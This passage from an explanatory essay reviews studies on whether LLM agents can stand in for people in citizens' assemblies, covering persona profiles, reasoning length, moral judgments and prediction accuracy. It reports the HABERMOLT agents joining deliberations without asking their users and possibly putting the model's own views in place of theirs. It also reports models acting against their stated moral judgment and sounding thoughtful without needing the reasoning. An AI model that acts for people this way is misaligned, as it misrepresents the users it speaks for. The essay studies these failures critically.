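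Flechtner tried to fix the agents' uniformity in a pilot with 60 discussions, giving them value profiles based on the survey answers of real assembly members. This raised starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level. The agents' agreement on considerations then rose nearly as much as people's does, but their agreement on policies did not rise. In the human assemblies, agreement rose more on policies than on considerations.

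Flechtner interprets this as a sign that the agents adjust their reasons to fit their preferences. If so, the match between the two should have improved, but the index fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, but it shows that giving agents different values is not enough to make them deliberate as people do.

Simulated groups may share some tendencies with human ones. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they decide in groups, and cites experiments in which people did too. But the human pattern is uncertain, because discussing the dilemmas made people less utilitarian in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*.

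### Sending an agent instead

A night-shift nurse who can't attend four weekends might prefer to send an AI agent that knows her views. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that offers this. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on what they think. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges it knows enough about, without asking the user. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks proposed group statements, and can propose one itself. As with the Habermas Machine, a voting rule picks the winner by comparing statements in pairs. Users can correct their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.

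By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues compared the opinions using a standard measure of text similarity, on which identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

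The agents may have filled gaps in their notes with the model's own views. But only 33 of the opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who ask to join a particular deliberation may already hold more unusual views. Similar texts can also express different opinions. For example, "the charge is fair" and "the charge is unfair" differ by only two letters.

Only eight of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion, even though the site emailed users weekly about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Some users may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked. A correction doesn't show whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind. Changing the notes affects only future opinions, so older mistakes remain unless the user finds and edits each one.

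Even an accurate agent would save the nurse time by skipping her deliberation. It would report the views she gave in the interview, while the people who attended would hear new arguments and might change their minds. Low and colleagues cite a stricter standard from Jarrett and colleagues, under which an agent succeeds only if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person present. To meet that standard, the nurse's agent would have to predict how the discussion would have changed her views.

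### Whether longer reasoning works like longer thought

Jang and colleagues ran their agents with reasoning switched off. Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often limit its length. That length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), looks like a machine version of time on task, and it is much easier to vary than the length of a citizens' assembly.

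Longer reasoning clearly helps on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. *FutureSim* (2026) tested it on forecasts of world events, which can be checked once the outcome is known. As GPT-5.5 reasoned more, its forecasts became more accurate and its stated probabilities more realistic. Most of the improvement came from switching reasoning on, and further improvement levelled off at the highest settings.

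There is good reason to expect smaller gains on contested questions. Much of the recent progress comes from training that rewards a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, and a program can't check the answer to a question such as whether a congestion charge is fair.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then at a light setting. Reasoning changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts. It changed the ethical theory that the model named as its basis more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. This suggests that reasoning changes the justification more readily than the answer. Some of both changes is probably noise, because even at the same setting, a model's verdicts differed across three attempts on up to seven of the 100 scenarios.

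The models seemed to converge on hard cases. In 21 scenarios, at least one model had initially disagreed with the others. With five models there are ten pairs, and the average number of agreeing pairs in these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7. But Madur picked out these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so almost any change in the answers would tend to increase agreement. Similarly, the other 79 scenarios started with full agreement and could only get worse, and in four of them one model broke away. Adding everything up, reasoning produced roughly 11 more agreeing pairs out of 1,000:

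$$21 \times (6.7 - 5.4) - 4 \times 4 \approx 11$$

That is very little convergence, though the reasoning settings were light. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used only 33 reasoning tokens on average, and Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, compared models with people on a more specific problem, in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their own health, for example by drinking heavily. In five of seven model families, reasoning made the models hold this patient more responsible, which brought them closer to human opinion. But it did not make them more willing to favour the other patient. About 68% of people would give the kidney to the patient who had not damaged their health, whereas most models preferred to decide at random, and reasoning if anything strengthened this preference.

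So the same extra reasoning can move a model's answers closer to people's on one question and further away on another. The comparison doesn't show who is right. It also doesn't show what people would decide after deliberating, because the human answers came from a survey. A group that discussed the case for a weekend might also have come to favor a lottery.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether longer reasoning makes models less sensitive to irrelevant details. It gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without an irrelevant feature known to sway people. In some, the feature was an arbitrary number that might pull an estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Models that reasoned were no less affected than similar models that didn't, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce these features' influence within any model.

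Kraishan allowed Claude Haiku 4.5 up to 8,192 tokens, but it used 620 on average, and GPT-5.1 used about 118 whatever the limit. The study therefore provides little evidence about very long reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering may have reduced anchoring more than longer reasoning did. With this instruction, anchoring fell in all five scenarios that tested it, but with so few scenarios this could still be chance (p = 0.057).

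*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) separates the length of reasoning from its content more directly. It studied two models that tended to act against their own moral judgment. Thinking about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to that judgment than an unrelated task of the same length did. In a small follow-up with one of the models, the researchers raised the reasoning limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens. The decision stayed the same in 12 of 16 scenarios, and the other four did not all change in the same direction.

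As in the human experiments on moral dilemmas, then, the instructions may matter more than the minutes or tokens.

Models' reasoning may resemble human deliberation only superficially. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that when people take longer over a difficult decision about which online posts to remove, models tend to use more tokens on it too. The paper notes that this correlation does not mean both reason in the same way. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that models have learned to sound like mature moral thinkers, which it calls "moral ventriloquism". Across more than 600 responses from 13 models, it found that each model used nearly the same style of argument for very different dilemmas. This consistency could also reflect firm principles, so the finding is not conclusive. But a long and thoughtful-looking explanation is poor evidence that the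 model needed it to reach its answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made models' moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

### Better models and richer profiles

An optimistic explanation is that these simulations failed because the models were weak and had almost no information about the people they represented, problems that both seem fixable. Four of the six models in the Shin-Kori study were small or fast versions, and none of the agents had interacted with the respondent it represented.

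Model size does seem to help. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the spread of human answers to questions from 20 datasets. A perfect prediction scored 100, and assuming every answer was equally common scored 0. Larger models did better, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Reasoning did not help, as the same model scored 39.5 with reasoning switched on.

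However, newer models are not reliably better. When Jang and colleagues compared agents with national surveys on eight policy questions, GPT-6-sol was off by 31 points on average and the much older GPT-4.1-mini by 30. Training a model to predict opinions may help more than switching to a newer one. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason toward answers that fit a person's political profile. This improved the models' predictions on American, European and Swiss politics but did not fully remove their bias.

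*Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes the best evidence for richer profiles, a study by Park and colleagues. They gave 1,052 Americans two-hour interviews, built an agent from each interview and had it answer a standard social survey. People don't always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers and the agent gets 68% right, the agent scores 68/80, or 85%. The interview-based agents averaged roughly 85%, compared with about 70% for agents given only demographic details.

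Giving agents more information about a person does not always make them much more accurate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested agents built from hundreds of a person's survey answers. Their accuracy was 0.748, against 0.746 for agents with only demographic details and 0.629 for random guessing. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports a similar result, with 0.757 for agents that had up to 500 of a person's answers and 0.765 for those with demographics alone. An interview may reveal things about how someone thinks that a long questionnaire doesn't, but the agents in these studies also had to predict different things, so it is hard to know how much the interview contributed. Switching on reasoning also made little difference in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), where it changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points while predictions took three to 21 times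 as long.

An agent that predicted all of a resident's current opinions would still supply only the starting point of a deliberation. To simulate the rest, it would have to change its opinions when she would, for the same reasons, and otherwise keep them. Park and colleagues did not test this, because they asked people what they thought at the time, not what they would think after hearing the other side.

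The city could run such a test when it next holds an assembly. Researchers would interview the members beforehand, build an agent from each interview, and give the agents the same briefing and expert evidence as the members. They would seal the agents' final answers before the first meeting and later compare them with each member's final answers. The agents would need to beat a forecast that nobody changes their mind, which no model did in the reactor case. They should also predict individual members' answers accurately, not just the average. A second human assembly on the same question would show how close a match to expect.
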